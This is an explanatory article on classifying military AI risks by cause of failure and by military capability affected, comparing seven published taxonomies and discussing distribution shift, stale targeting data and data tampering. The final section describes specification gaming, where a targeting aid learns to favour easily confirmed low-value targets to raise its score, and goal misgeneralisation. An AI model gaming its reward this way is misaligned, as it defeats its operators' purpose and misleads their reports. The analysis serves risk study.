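# Classifying the risks of military AI by cause of failure and by capability affected

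## What military AI is, and why its risks are sorted by cause and by consequence

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from analysing intelligence and planning operations to ordering spare parts and guiding weapons. Most current systems learn from data. Engineers adjust a model until its outputs fit a large number of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Such a system often fails for reasons that have little to do with the job it is doing, but the harm from a failure depends heavily on that job. Analysts therefore sort the risks of military AI twice, once by the cause of a failure and once by the military capability that fails and the harm that follows.

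Suppose an army trains an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to photographs, to tell types of vehicle apart. Almost all its training pictures come from dry country, and in snow it tends to mistake covered lorries for armoured troop carriers. A repair depot uses the classifier to send maintenance photographs to the right workshop. When it mislabels a lorry, the photograph goes to the carrier mechanics, who send it on. An intelligence cell uses the same classifier on drone footage to propose targets. When it mislabels a farmer's lorry, the lorry is listed as a troop carrier, and an officer has a minute to notice the mistake. The same gap in the training pictures causes the same wrong label in both places, but the error wastes a few minutes' work at the depot and could kill the farmer.

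The example is invented, but armed forces have encountered this flaw. Project Maven, a US programme that began in 2017 by applying image recognition to drone footage, had models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The figures come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, as cited in the review *Point, click, destroy*, which adds that snow in Ukraine also caused problems. Engineers call such a difference between training data and conditions of use a distribution shift. Another review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The programme has since grown considerably, and according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry,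 2026), US Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven's software to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That averages one target every 86 seconds, divided among however many people were checking them.

### A general-purpose technology

AI is a general-purpose technology, which means that, like electricity, it is used in many sectors and changes how each of them works. The same classifier can therefore be used in a depot and in an intelligence cell. The idea comes from economics, where the usual reference is Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper on "engines of growth". Ding and Dafoe (2023) applied it to armed forces in *Engines of power*. They say that such a technology keeps improving for a long time, spreads into many different uses, and brings its full benefit only when neighbouring technologies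 change as well. For instance, factories needed new machine tools before electric motors could drive each machine separately. Ding and Dafoe do not count aircraft propulsion because its range of uses is small, although it improves steadily and combines well with other technologies.

Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that armed forces will probably use AI as widely as they use computers or electricity, in logistics, personnel and training as well as in combat, because it is not a discrete thing like a fighter jet. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, had likewise contrasted AI with a missile, a submarine and a tank. Later sources support this view. Madhavan and Sahu (2024), in *A Survey of Military AI Technologies*, found AI in use in battlefield healthcare and maintenance as well as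 in drones and target identification. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace its use as far as the military bureaucracy, and would rather drop the word because it covers so much. The US Department of Defense now wants an "AI-first" force "across all components", according to a January 2026 strategy quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a programme that covers campaign planning, the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI agents for office work.

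Sorting risks by type of weapon suits a technology like AI badly, as Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity shows. In the 1880s and 1890s, engineers and journalists expected electric weapons, including rays of destruction. The rays never appeared, and electricity was used in searchlights, firing circuits for guns, telephones and wireless. If a war ministry in 1910 had listed electrical risks under "electric weapons", the list would have included almost nothing about what happened at Tannenberg in 1914. The Russian army there was short of equipment and of people who could encrypt its messages, and one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans read its marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. A list by weapon type would have worked well for submarines, which Ding and Dafoe use for comparison, because nearly all of their military effect came through a single kind of vessel.

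A current rule has the same gap. Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover decision-support systems, the software that analyses information and recommends targets or courses of action to a human decision-maker. The classifier in the intelligence cell is this kind of software, and so is much of what governments are now buying. A risk list limited to autonomous weapons would leave it out. According to Kraus, the latest US defence budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, compared with $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

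Weapon lists are still useful, because inspectors can count weapons and a failure in a weapon kills more directly than a failure in a filing system. The electricity argument also has weaknesses. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that it rests on a single historical case, and that some AI systems act autonomously, which electricity never did. Their forecast of a slow spread over decades looks doubtful now that Maven has gone from approval to use in all six US armed services in under ten years, though they would reply that owning a system is easier than reorganising an army around it. The case against sorting by weapon alone requires only that militaries use AI for many purposes, and the evidence for that is clear.

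### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, which studies whether people can justifiably trust a computer system, offers a better way to sort the risks of military AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the field's terms.

A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Correct service means doing what the system is for. A written specification can get that wrong, so people may disagree about whether a failure took place. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant. For example, a shortage of snowy pictures in a classifier's training data has no effect in summer, until the first winter photograph activates the fault.

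What happens after the failure matters most for military AI. If one system relies on the output of another, the failure of the first is a fault for the second, and the sequence starts again there. "System" here includes people as well as machines, so the chain can run from a dataset through two or three programs to an officer and then to a battery of guns.

| Link in the chain | Repair depot | Target proposals |
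|---|---|---|
| Fault | Too few snowy training pictures | Too few snowy training pictures |
| Error | High internal score for "troop carrier" | High internal score for "troop carrier" |
| Failure of the classifier | Wrong label on a lorry | Wrong label on a lorry |
| Fault for the next system | False entry in a workshop queue | False entry in a list of targets |
| Capability affected | Keeping vehicles in repair | Identifying targets |
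| Harm if nobody catches it | Lost working time | A strike on a civilian |

Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, because a redundant component masks them or the system never needs the part of its state that is wrong. A failure can also occur without leading to further consequences. In 1983, as Scharre recounts, a Soviet satellite warning system failed when it mistook sunlight reflected off cloud tops for five American missiles and reported a launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who received the report, judged that the system was malfunctioning, and the false alarm went no further.

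Mislabelling the depot column can also cause harm. If the software's labels are also used to count the troop carriers fit for service, and it labels twenty lorries photographed in snow as carriers, the count will include twenty carriers that the brigade does not have. A planner who relies on that count may send infantry somewhere without transport. The harm depends on who uses the output next, which the word "logistics" on the software contract does not reliably show.

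The cause label names the fault at the start of this chain, here a gap in the training data. The consequence label names the capability that the force lost at the end, how it failed, and the resulting harm. The list of possible causes is the *cause axis*, and the list of affected capabilities, with their failures and harms, is the *consequence axis*. A *two-axis taxonomy* is a classification that gives each risk one label from each axis. It does not label the steps in between, such as the officer's minute of checking.

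Investigators partly decide where the chain begins, and the word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault reflects this. One investigator will stop at the missing pictures, while another will also ask who accepted the model without a winter trial.

The word "vulnerability" changes meaning from field to field. Avižienis and colleagues define it as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm, such as a programming mistake that a hacker exploits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers, extends the word to weaknesses in how institutions adopt and govern AI. A *technical vulnerability* is, more narrowly, a weakness in a model, its data or its computing infrastructure that can lead to failure, with or without an attacker. The snow problem is an example, since either the weather or an enemy with white paint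 can trigger it. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, count 31 classes of security weakness in generative AI alone.

The consequence axis uses *capability* as military planners do, to mean something a force must be able to do, such as identify targets or warn of attack. AI developers use the word for a model's skill. A force can buy a highly skilled model and still lose the capability if the model's output arrives too late or nobody believes it. The briefing book defines *consequence* as what happens when failures occur, including the scale and duration of the harm.

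### Uses and limits of a taxonomy

Crossing two lists produces a grid, and anyone who finds an empty square can ask whether that combination is impossible or nobody has looked for it. Avižienis and colleagues used this method to classify faults. They took eight two-way distinctions, including hardware or software and malicious or not, which allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Many of these make no sense, since a natural fault such as one caused by a cosmic ray can't be malicious, and they identified 31 as likely. A military grid with a square for software that recommends targets would have shown the drafters of a weapons directive that they were leaving such software out.

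The grid also lets readers compare risks. The depot and the intelligence cell share a cause, so one purchase of winter pictures helps both. Several systems that share a flawed component, dataset or supplier can also fail at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. A list organized by weapon type would repeat that problem many times without showing that the entries share a cause. Grouping risks by consequence points to a different kind of remedy. A wrong target may result from thin data or a hacked model, and a careful check before the strike may catch it in either case.

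The two labels also identify who should act. The supplier can retrain the classifier, but only the command responsible for targeting can decide how many checks a proposed target has to pass. Identifying both is useful because, as the Federation of American Scientists observes, many institutions are organised around particular sectors, while the risks of AI span several sectors.

A taxonomy cannot supply probabilities. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) quotes a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that treats risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. The label "gap in training data, target identification" gives neither. To estimate the danger to the farmer, an analyst would need to know how often drones fly over snow, how often the classifier errs when they do, and how often such an error gets past the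 people checking. Those numbers are scarce. Scharre noted in 2019 that the driverless-car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on public roads, while armed forces had little or no reliable data from war. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have since given some armed forces more data, but it may be no better a guide to the next war than the Afghan success rate was to the Philippines.

There is also no agreed way to measure these risks in general. Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus on measures of dependability in 2004, and the Federation of American Scientists still described the evidence on AI risk as limited in 2026. Puscas, who drew up a taxonomy for the UN's disarmament research institute, states that it does not identify priority areas. Counting the entries in each square of the grid would not show which risks are greatest, since a full square may only mean that more people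 have studied it.

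## The published taxonomies compared

Seven classifications published between 2020 and 2026 cover the risks of military AI, wholly or in part. Their contents overlap a good deal, but they group risks by different principles, and the principle determines whether a reader can tell the cause of a failure from its result. The example of the classifier in the repair depot and the intelligence cell is a fair test, because a classification for armed forces should show that the fault is the same in both places but far more dangerous in the intelligence cell.

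### One label for each risk

The simplest method gives each risk a single label. In a 2020 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Forrest Morgan and colleagues divided the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. Puscas, who describes their scheme in her own taxonomy, notes that it takes the perspective of the United States. The labels describe kinds of concern, and one event can raise all three. Suppose snow leads the classifier to put a farmer's lorry on the target list, and an aircraft destroys it. Lawyers will ask whether the strike was legal, and commanders will ask whether they can still use the software. If the lorry was on the wrong side of a border, the government may also face a risk of war. None of the labels identifies the cause of the error, in this case snow.

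Ardi Janjeva and colleagues' 2023 guide for UK policymakers came from two British research centres, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. In Puscas's account, it instead sorts risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they may occur, from design, training and testing to long-term deployment and diffusion. That suits a government that wants to know when to step in. But a dormant fault such as the shortage of snowy pictures is hard to place because it arises in training, where it can be fixed, and shows only in use, where it does damage.

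Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene, who wrote CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), fixed the outcome in advance and listed the ways of reaching it. The outcome is "strategic risk", by which they mean an increased risk of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war between the two countries. They preferred this phrase to the more usual "strategic stability" because the latter has many competing definitions. They describe five pathways, or causal links, through which military AI could raise the risk:

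- improvements in individual capabilities that together give China a military edge;
- effects on decision-making and information;
- uncrewed autonomous systems;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance;
- command, control and communications.

The entries on surveillance and command name things a force must be able to do, so the list is fairly close to a list of military capabilities. The intelligence cell's error clearly fits in it, but the depot's error does not, because a misdirected maintenance photograph will not bring two nuclear powers closer to war. Not every pathway involves a failure, since AI that works properly could give China a military edge that would worry Washington.

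These choices suit CNAS's intended readers, who were policymakers and scholars in the United States and allied countries. CNAS discusses limiting China's military AI while advancing America's own, managing American systems responsibly, and diplomacy. An official choosing among these responses has little use for a list of software faults. The viewpoint limits who else can use CNAS's list, since an analyst in Beijing who followed the same method would probably put an American advantage first.

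The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) is an international body of experts that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) sorts risks and opportunities together by context: peace and security, the conduct of armed conflict, and matters beyond armed conflict. It discusses responsibility and accountability separately. The recommendations are organized differently, with some that apply generally, some for each stage of a system's life, and others for states, militaries or industry. A matrix of use cases is sorted by application, and the commission's chair, Byung-se Yun, stresses that it goes beyond autonomous weapons.

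Context matters because armed forces do more than fight wars, and different rules apply to their other tasks. GC REAIM lists border security, counter-piracy, peace operations and disaster relief among the tasks of a modern military. The classifier that fails in snow could be used in any of these. A soldier at war may normally destroy an enemy troop carrier, but a border guard in peacetime may not, so the same wrong label leads to a different decision. An analyst who knew only the cause of the error and the capability it damaged would miss this difference. However, "armed conflict" is a very broad heading that covers mistaken strikes, muddled supply chains and hacked drones.

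### Two lists joined by examples

Puscas comes closer to separating cause from consequence. She mentions other ways to divide the subject, such as by phase of the targeting process or by whether AI acts in the physical or digital world. Her own taxonomy has two clusters of three categories each, and she drew on the structure of an existing taxonomy of the security risks of commercial space missions.

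| Cluster | Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI technology | Safety | Unintended failures that stem from how engineers build a system and how it works | Brittleness, badly specified tasks |
| Risks of AI technology | Cybersecurity | Deliberate attacks on the way a system learns or acts | Attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Risks of AI technology | Human–machine interaction | Accidents and misuse that arise when people work with a system, even one that performs well | Automation bias, badly calibrated trust |
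| Risks to global security | Miscalculation | Decisions that rest on a wrong reading of an adversary or a situation | Forecasting tools, language models in intelligence work |
| Risks to global security | Escalation | Growth in the scope or intensity of a conflict, intended or not | Nuclear risks, disinformation |
| Risks to global security | Proliferation | The spread of new weapons and of AI itself | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons |

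A brittle system works well under narrow conditions and fails outside them, as the classifier does in snow. An attack on confidentiality extracts information about a model, an attack on integrity corrupts its behaviour, and an attack on availability slows or stops it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is the best-known form of badly calibrated trust, which also includes trusting a good system too little.

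Puscas drew up the taxonomy for a project on confidence-building measures, the steps by which states reduce mistrust and ambiguity between them, for instance by exchanging information or accepting limits on military activity. The project began by mapping the risks and was then to look for possible measures. She therefore counts something as a risk if it could make armed conflict more likely, raise tension between states, or have effects that states would struggle to contain. The project's purpose also explains the taxonomy's structure. The technology cluster gives diplomats a shared vocabulary for what goes wrong inside AI systems, and the security cluster lists the outcomes they are trying to prevent.

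This leaves a gap between the clusters. Before a faulty classifier can lead to war, a force must lose the ability to do something, such as tell troop carriers from lorries, and Puscas has no category for that step. Her examples could help define one. She observes that AI used in logistics might send supplies to the wrong place, which would be easier to correct than a targeting system firing on an ally. She also imagines a fault in software that plans the maintenance of fighter jets. The fault might only put the system out of action, which may never concern diplomats, or it might lead to a failure that kills people during a bombing exercise.

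Puscas also presents the two clusters as separate lists, not as a three-by-three grid that would classify each risk under both. Examples connect the clusters, most visibly a set of invented incidents. In one, a surveillance drone's navigation software fails over cluttered terrain near a disputed border, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. In another, someone tampers with the categories in a drone's targeting data, the software identifies civilian buses as military vehicles, and the operators approve a strike. In a third, an air-defence system mistakes glare on the horizon for incoming missiles and starts launching interceptors within seconds.

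These incidents would fill only some of the nine squares. All of them end in possible escalation, so the squares for miscalculation and proliferation would have to be filled from Puscas's prose. The row for human–machine interaction would have no incident of its own. Overtrust contributes to the bus incident, where the operators act quickly on the software's high confidence score, but only as a second cause alongside the tampering.

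Some squares would stay empty because proliferation often requires no failure. Puscas cites work from 2022 in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues used commercial and open-source software to design new molecules, many of them toxic. The software did not fail, so a cause axis that lists reasons for failure has no entry for this case. The security cluster is therefore broader than a list of the consequences of failure. Its categories can also follow one another in time. Puscas calls miscalculation a possible precursor to escalation, so a misread radar picture that leads to an exchange of fire belongs under both.

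The incidents are hypothetical, and Puscas says that the worst cases had not occurred when she wrote and remained partly speculative. They show roughly how a technical fault could lead to a crisis, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that would happen.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) breaks risk down with a formula that is common in US national security work:

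**Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence**

Threat means the actors, intentions and capabilities that can lead to harm. Vulnerability means the weak points that let a threat take effect. Consequence is the resulting harm, which depends partly on how the damage spreads and how people respond to it. The Federation calculates threat as intent multiplied by capability, where "capability" means what an attacker can do.

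Threats, vulnerabilities and consequences each have their own categories. The actors behind threats range from major powers to criminals and terrorists. Technical vulnerabilities include contaminated data, little evidence about how systems behave in war, and dependence on commercial computing and electricity. Institutional vulnerabilities include a shortage of staff who understand both the models and the operations, and performance targets that reward fielding AI quickly over testing it well. The Federation of American Scientists sorts consequences by size, duration and how deeply they affect society.

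Consequence distinguishes the risk at the depot from the risk in the intelligence cell. Suppose an enemy learns about the snow problem and starts painting vehicles white. The enemy's intentions and the classifier's weakness are the same in both places, so an analyst who multiplied only threat by vulnerability would measure how likely the classifier is to go wrong and give both uses the same score. The scores would differ only if the analyst included the third factor, consequence, because an error at the depot wastes an hour's work and one in the intelligence cell causes a death.

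Separating threat from vulnerability is also useful because different people can act on them. Puscas's cybersecurity category combines the attacker and the weakness. In the formula, the enemy's wish to deceive the classifier is a threat, and the classifier's difficulty with white vehicles is a vulnerability. An army can reduce that vulnerability by buying better training images, even if the enemy still wants to deceive the classifier. According to the Federation of American Scientists, vulnerability is often the factor that defenders can influence most directly.

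The formula fits accidents badly because it makes risk depend on intent. Snow has no intent, so the formula, read literally, gives a threat of zero and a risk of zero, even though the farmer's lorry is still on the target list. The Federation of American Scientists plainly does not mean this, since its discussion of consequences includes inadvertent failures by people and systems. An analyst could repair the formula by replacing threat with the chance of a triggering event, such as an enemy's use of paint or a heavy snowfall.

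Whether the multiplication means anything depends on what the factors stand for. If they are probabilities and amounts, it follows from the ordinary rules of probability. For an attack that an enemy attempts at most once a year:

Expected harm per year = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × average harm from a success

P stands for probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attempt in a given year is 20 per cent, the chance that it works is 10 per cent, and a success kills 50 people on average. The expected toll is 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1 death a year. On these figures, nobody dies in 98 years out of 100, and an average of 50 people die in each of the other two. A system that killed exactly one person every year would get the same score, though a government might reasonably fear the rarer, larger loss more.

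Armed forces rarely have such figures for AI, so analysts may instead score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, but the results can be meaningless. Suppose a false missile warning gets 2 for threat, 2 for vulnerability and 5 for consequence, which makes 20. A corrupted supply order gets 3, 3 and 2, which makes 18, so the missile warning ranks higher. But the scores show only the order of the levels, which the numbers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 would show equally well. On that scale the missile warning gets 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 and the supply order gets 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, so the ranking reverses without any new information about either risk.

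Even with good figures, a change in one factor may change another. Suppose the army in the earlier example improves its classifier, so that an attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time instead of 10. If the enemy responds by trying harder, and the chance of an attempt doubles to 40 per cent, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.05 × 50, which is again one death a year. The Federation of American Scientists warns that attackers adapt, vulnerabilities shift in response to defences, and consequences change how people behave afterwards. A weakness in the oversight of a very capable AI system might even turn the system into a threat. The Federation concludes that the formula should be treated as a heuristic rather than a literal equation, and refers readers to a 2008 paper by Louis Anthony Cox on the formula's limits in the analysis of terrorist attacks.

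Even without measured values, the formula implies that the risk falls to zero if any factor does, and that it falls if one factor falls while the others stay the same. That is enough for the Federation of American Scientists, which uses the formula to ask where a government can intervene. Vaccination greatly reduced the danger from polio without eliminating the virus, because it left fewer people susceptible and gave the virus fewer chances to spread. During the Cold War, hotlines made the superpowers less vulnerable to misreading each other. Later, the New START treaty aimed to limit the possible consequences of a nuclear war by limiting arsenals. An official can reason about military AI in the same way without numbers, but would need them to rank the risk of a missile-warning system against that of a supply system.

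The framework came out of workshops on biology, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and military AI, which more than 300 people attended. It is mainly for policymakers, and its recommendations, such as stronger testing and closer control over how institutions deploy AI, are grouped by which of the three factors they reduce. It lists items under each factor separately instead of crossing the factors in a grid. A reader can find thin evidence under vulnerability and the loss of time to decide in a crisis under consequence, but has to work out how the first might lead to the second.

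### Two sets of labels for the same risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closest to a two-axis classification, though it covers AI in general rather than military AI. It gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them by origin and by effect. The group adapted its categories from two earlier taxonomies, which it tested on the collected risks and revised until they fitted.

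The causal taxonomy has three parts. *Entity* records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk. *Intent* records whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" option for cases that are mixed or unclear, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. The domain taxonomy has seven headings, divided into 24 subdomains:

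- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human–computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

Slattery and colleagues could place 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in the causal taxonomy and 1,506 in the domain taxonomy. At least 1,261 risks are therefore in both (1,480 + 1,506 − 1,725), and anyone with the database can cross-tabulate those risks by cause and domain. Neither Puscas's lists nor the Federation's formula allows this.

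The totals reflect which risks people have written about. AI systems cause 42 per cent of the risks in the causal taxonomy, and humans cause 38 per cent. Intentional and unintentional risks each account for 35 per cent. Sixty-two per cent of the risks arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that this focus on deployed systems may lead people to overlook dangers that arise during development, but they add that the right balance would depend on evidence about how frequent and severe the risks are. The repository does not contain that evidence, nor does it cover how risks affect one another.

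The snow problem shows why the repository would not suit armed forces as it stands. The problem fits most naturally under the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail under varying conditions. That subdomain describes a cause of failure, although it sits in the taxonomy of effects. The depot and the intelligence cell would both get this label and the same causal labels, so the repository would not distinguish the wasted hour from the farmer's death. Neither set of labels records what the army was using the classifier for.

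A military version would therefore need a different list of effects, made up of capabilities such as identifying targets, warning of attack and maintaining vehicles. Slattery and colleagues put the use of weapons under "malicious actors and misuse", in a subdomain that also covers cyberattacks and mass harm. That is reasonable for a civilian database, but an army that uses targeting software lawfully is neither malicious nor misusing it, even though the software is among the most dangerous things the army owns.

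The causal labels would need changes too. "Human" covers both an enemy who corrupts the training data and a tired officer who approves a bad target, and a military would want to separate these because it can retrain the officer but not the enemy. Intent is even harder to classify, because in war a commander may intend to kill and the software may work perfectly, whereas harm in civilian life usually means something has gone wrong. The label would have to record whose intention it describes (the supplier's, the user's or the enemy's) and whether that party intended the harm. Timing would need more than a division into before and after deployment, since a force may retrain a model during a campaign. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that continuous updating already blurs this division for civilian systems. Peace, crisis and war might be more useful categories.

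Slattery and colleagues excluded frameworks that deal with a single sector, so a framework that covers only armed forces would not have qualified for their collection. A military team would have to repeat the search with single-sector frameworks included.

It should also test whether different people assign the same labels, which Slattery and colleagues have not yet done with coders from outside their group. The snow problem suggests that coders would disagree even when following the definitions. One might blame the AI system, which produced the wrong label after deployment, while another might blame the people who chose the training pictures before deployment.

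### No agreed standard

There is no agreed standard for classifying the risks of military AI. Puscas wrote in 2023 that a holistic framework for understanding the risks and their connections was lacking, and later classifications have not converged on one. GC REAIM sorted the risks by context and the Federation of American Scientists by risk factor. Frameworks for the risks of AI in general also differ in coverage. Those that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, ranging from 1 to 20.

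The taxonomies also differ in how they use individual terms. In Puscas's summary of the RAND scheme, "strategic" is one of three kinds of risk, while CNAS uses "strategic risk" for any increased danger of war between the United States and China. The placement of automation bias varies even more. Puscas counts it among the risks of the technology, which are causes. The Federation of American Scientists discusses it under institutional vulnerabilities. The repository lists overreliance on AI under human–computer interaction, which is part of its taxonomy of effects. A government's counts of human error under these three schemes would therefore not be comparable.

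Some of this variety is harmless, since a diplomat and a software auditor need different lists, but it becomes a problem when officials want to compare or pool findings. The existing work supplies most of the parts for a two-axis classification of military AI. Puscas's technology cluster is a good start on the causes, the CNAS pathways suggest some of the capabilities, and the repository supplies the practice of giving each risk both kinds of label. But none of the seven has a full list of military capabilities and the ways each can fail, set against a separate list of causes.

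| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Are cause and consequence separate? | Does it cross them? | Audience or viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2020) | Kind of concern: ethical and legal, operational, strategic | No | No | US perspective |
| Janjeva and colleagues (2023) | Stage of the system's life | No | No | UK policymakers |
| CNAS (2023) | Pathway to conflict between the US and China | Partly: several pathways lead to one fixed outcome | No | US and allied policymakers and scholars |
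| Puscas (2023) | Risks of the technology; risks to global security | Largely | No, examples connect the lists | States discussing confidence-building measures |
| GC REAIM (2025) | Context of use; stage of life for some recommendations | No | No | States, militaries and industry |
| Federation of American Scientists (2026) | Threat, vulnerability and consequence | Yes, with cause split in two | No, it multiplies them | Mainly policymakers |
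| Slattery and colleagues (2026) | Causal features; domain of effect | Mostly, but some domains are causes | Possible, since most entries have both labels | Developers, regulators, auditors and researchers, for AI in general |

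## Technical causes of failure

The technical causes of failure lie in a model, in its data, or in the computers and networks that run it. Different causes can produce the same output. A model may label a lorry as a troop carrier because its training pictures lacked snow, because someone tampered with them, or because an enemy painted the lorry. To classify the failure by cause, an investigator has to examine what went into the system and what the system did with it.

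### Conditions the training data did not cover

Distribution shift, which caused the snow problem, occurs when a model receives an input unlike most of its training data. During training, a model learns to use whatever features separate the labels in its examples, whether or not those features matter. Suppose most troop carriers in the classifier's training pictures have smooth, pale roofs, and most lorries have dark canvas covers. The classifier then learns to rely on roof colour to tell them apart. Snow makes every roof smooth and pale, so the classifier labels a snow-covered lorry as a troop carrier.

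When an input is unlike anything in a classifier's training data, the output still looks normal, because a typical classifier divides 100 per cent probability among its existing labels and seldom has one for unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, states that AI models cannot robustly detect when an input falls outside their training data. It adds that inputs often drift away from the training data gradually. Landscapes change in satellite images, dirt builds up on a sensor, or someone updates the sensor's software, and a model that passed its trials slowly gets worse even though nobody has altered it.

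Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a brittle model can fail because of a change a person would consider irrelevant. They also describe a less obvious cause of such failures, in which engineers train a weapon's software on pictures from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it to do well there. The software may then perform badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical pictures. An auditor who checked only whether the training data included jungle would miss the problem.

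In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent". He was more worried that its own confidence rating was 90 percent.

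About 75 in every 100 identifications were wrong, compared with the roughly 10 expected from the system's confidence. A common safeguard, having a person check low-confidence identifications, would have caught few of these errors because the system had reported high confidence in them.

The 90 per cent figure was the program's own estimate of its accuracy, not a measured success rate. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. His 25 per cent was a spoken estimate, and the report does not give the number of trials. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change reduced accuracy. The test is now five years old and is weak evidence of how accurate today's programs are, but it does show that a program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls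 sharply.

More data would help, but a carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every side far more easily than an air force can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers therefore generate artificial pictures from real ones. These can fill gaps that developers know about, such as a missing camera angle, but are less likely to fill gaps nobody has noticed.

An investigator can identify distribution shift after a failure by comparing the failed inputs with the training data and calculating the error rate for each condition. If the classifier mislabels 2 per cent of lorries on dry ground and 40 per cent in snow, and retraining with winter pictures reduces the error rate in snow to 3 per cent, shift is the likely cause. The army can only do this if it kept the drone footage and has access to the training data, which may belong to the supplier.

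Software can also process its data correctly and still give a wrong answer because the data are out of date. During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab. According to The Decoder, US investigators considered American forces likely responsible, and the *Los Angeles Times* later reported technical failures that supported this conclusion. The targeting databases were ageing, and the military had missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school. Retraining a model would not correct such a record. Comparing dates usually reveals this kind of failure, because the database entry is older than the change on the ground. Some targeting experts hope that software will help by automatically checking targets against public maps and passing anomalies to a person.

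### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Engineers train many systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting the model to raise the score. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the score is almost always a stand-in for what people want. A system may raise the score in a way that defeats the purpose, which researchers call *specification gaming*. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a targeting aid that learns to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of important ones.

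A calculation with invented figures shows how that could happen. Suppose the software earns one point for each target that analysts confirm. An hour spent looking for supply lorries yields 0.9 confirmed targets on average. A search for a headquarters takes ten hours and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, which yields 0.03 an hour, so looking for lorries scores 30 times as much. But if the commander considers a headquarters worth 50 lorries, an hour of looking for one is worth 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 lorries, compared with 0.9 for an hour of looking for lorries. The commander would want the software to look for headquarters, but it has been trained to look for lorries, and the record number of confirmed targets in the monthly report would hide the problem.

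A system can also learn the wrong goal even when trainers reward the right one, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose trainers reward a system only for finding hostile vehicles, but in every exercise the hostile vehicles come from the east. "Find hostile vehicles" and "find vehicles coming from the east" then earn the same score, so training cannot separate them. In a war on two fronts, the system might track a convoy of refugees from the east and ignore tanks from the west. Like distribution shift, goal misgeneralisation appears when conditions change, but this system can still tell vehicles apart, unlike the classifier in snow, and tracks the wrong ones.

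Investigators can distinguish a badly chosen score from a wrongly learned goal by rerunning the system under its original training conditions. A system trained on a badly chosen score will misbehave there too, and still score highly. A system that learned the wrong goal will do what its trainers intended until someone changes the conditions so that the two goals require different actions, for instance by sending hostile vehicles from a direction not used in training in a simulator.

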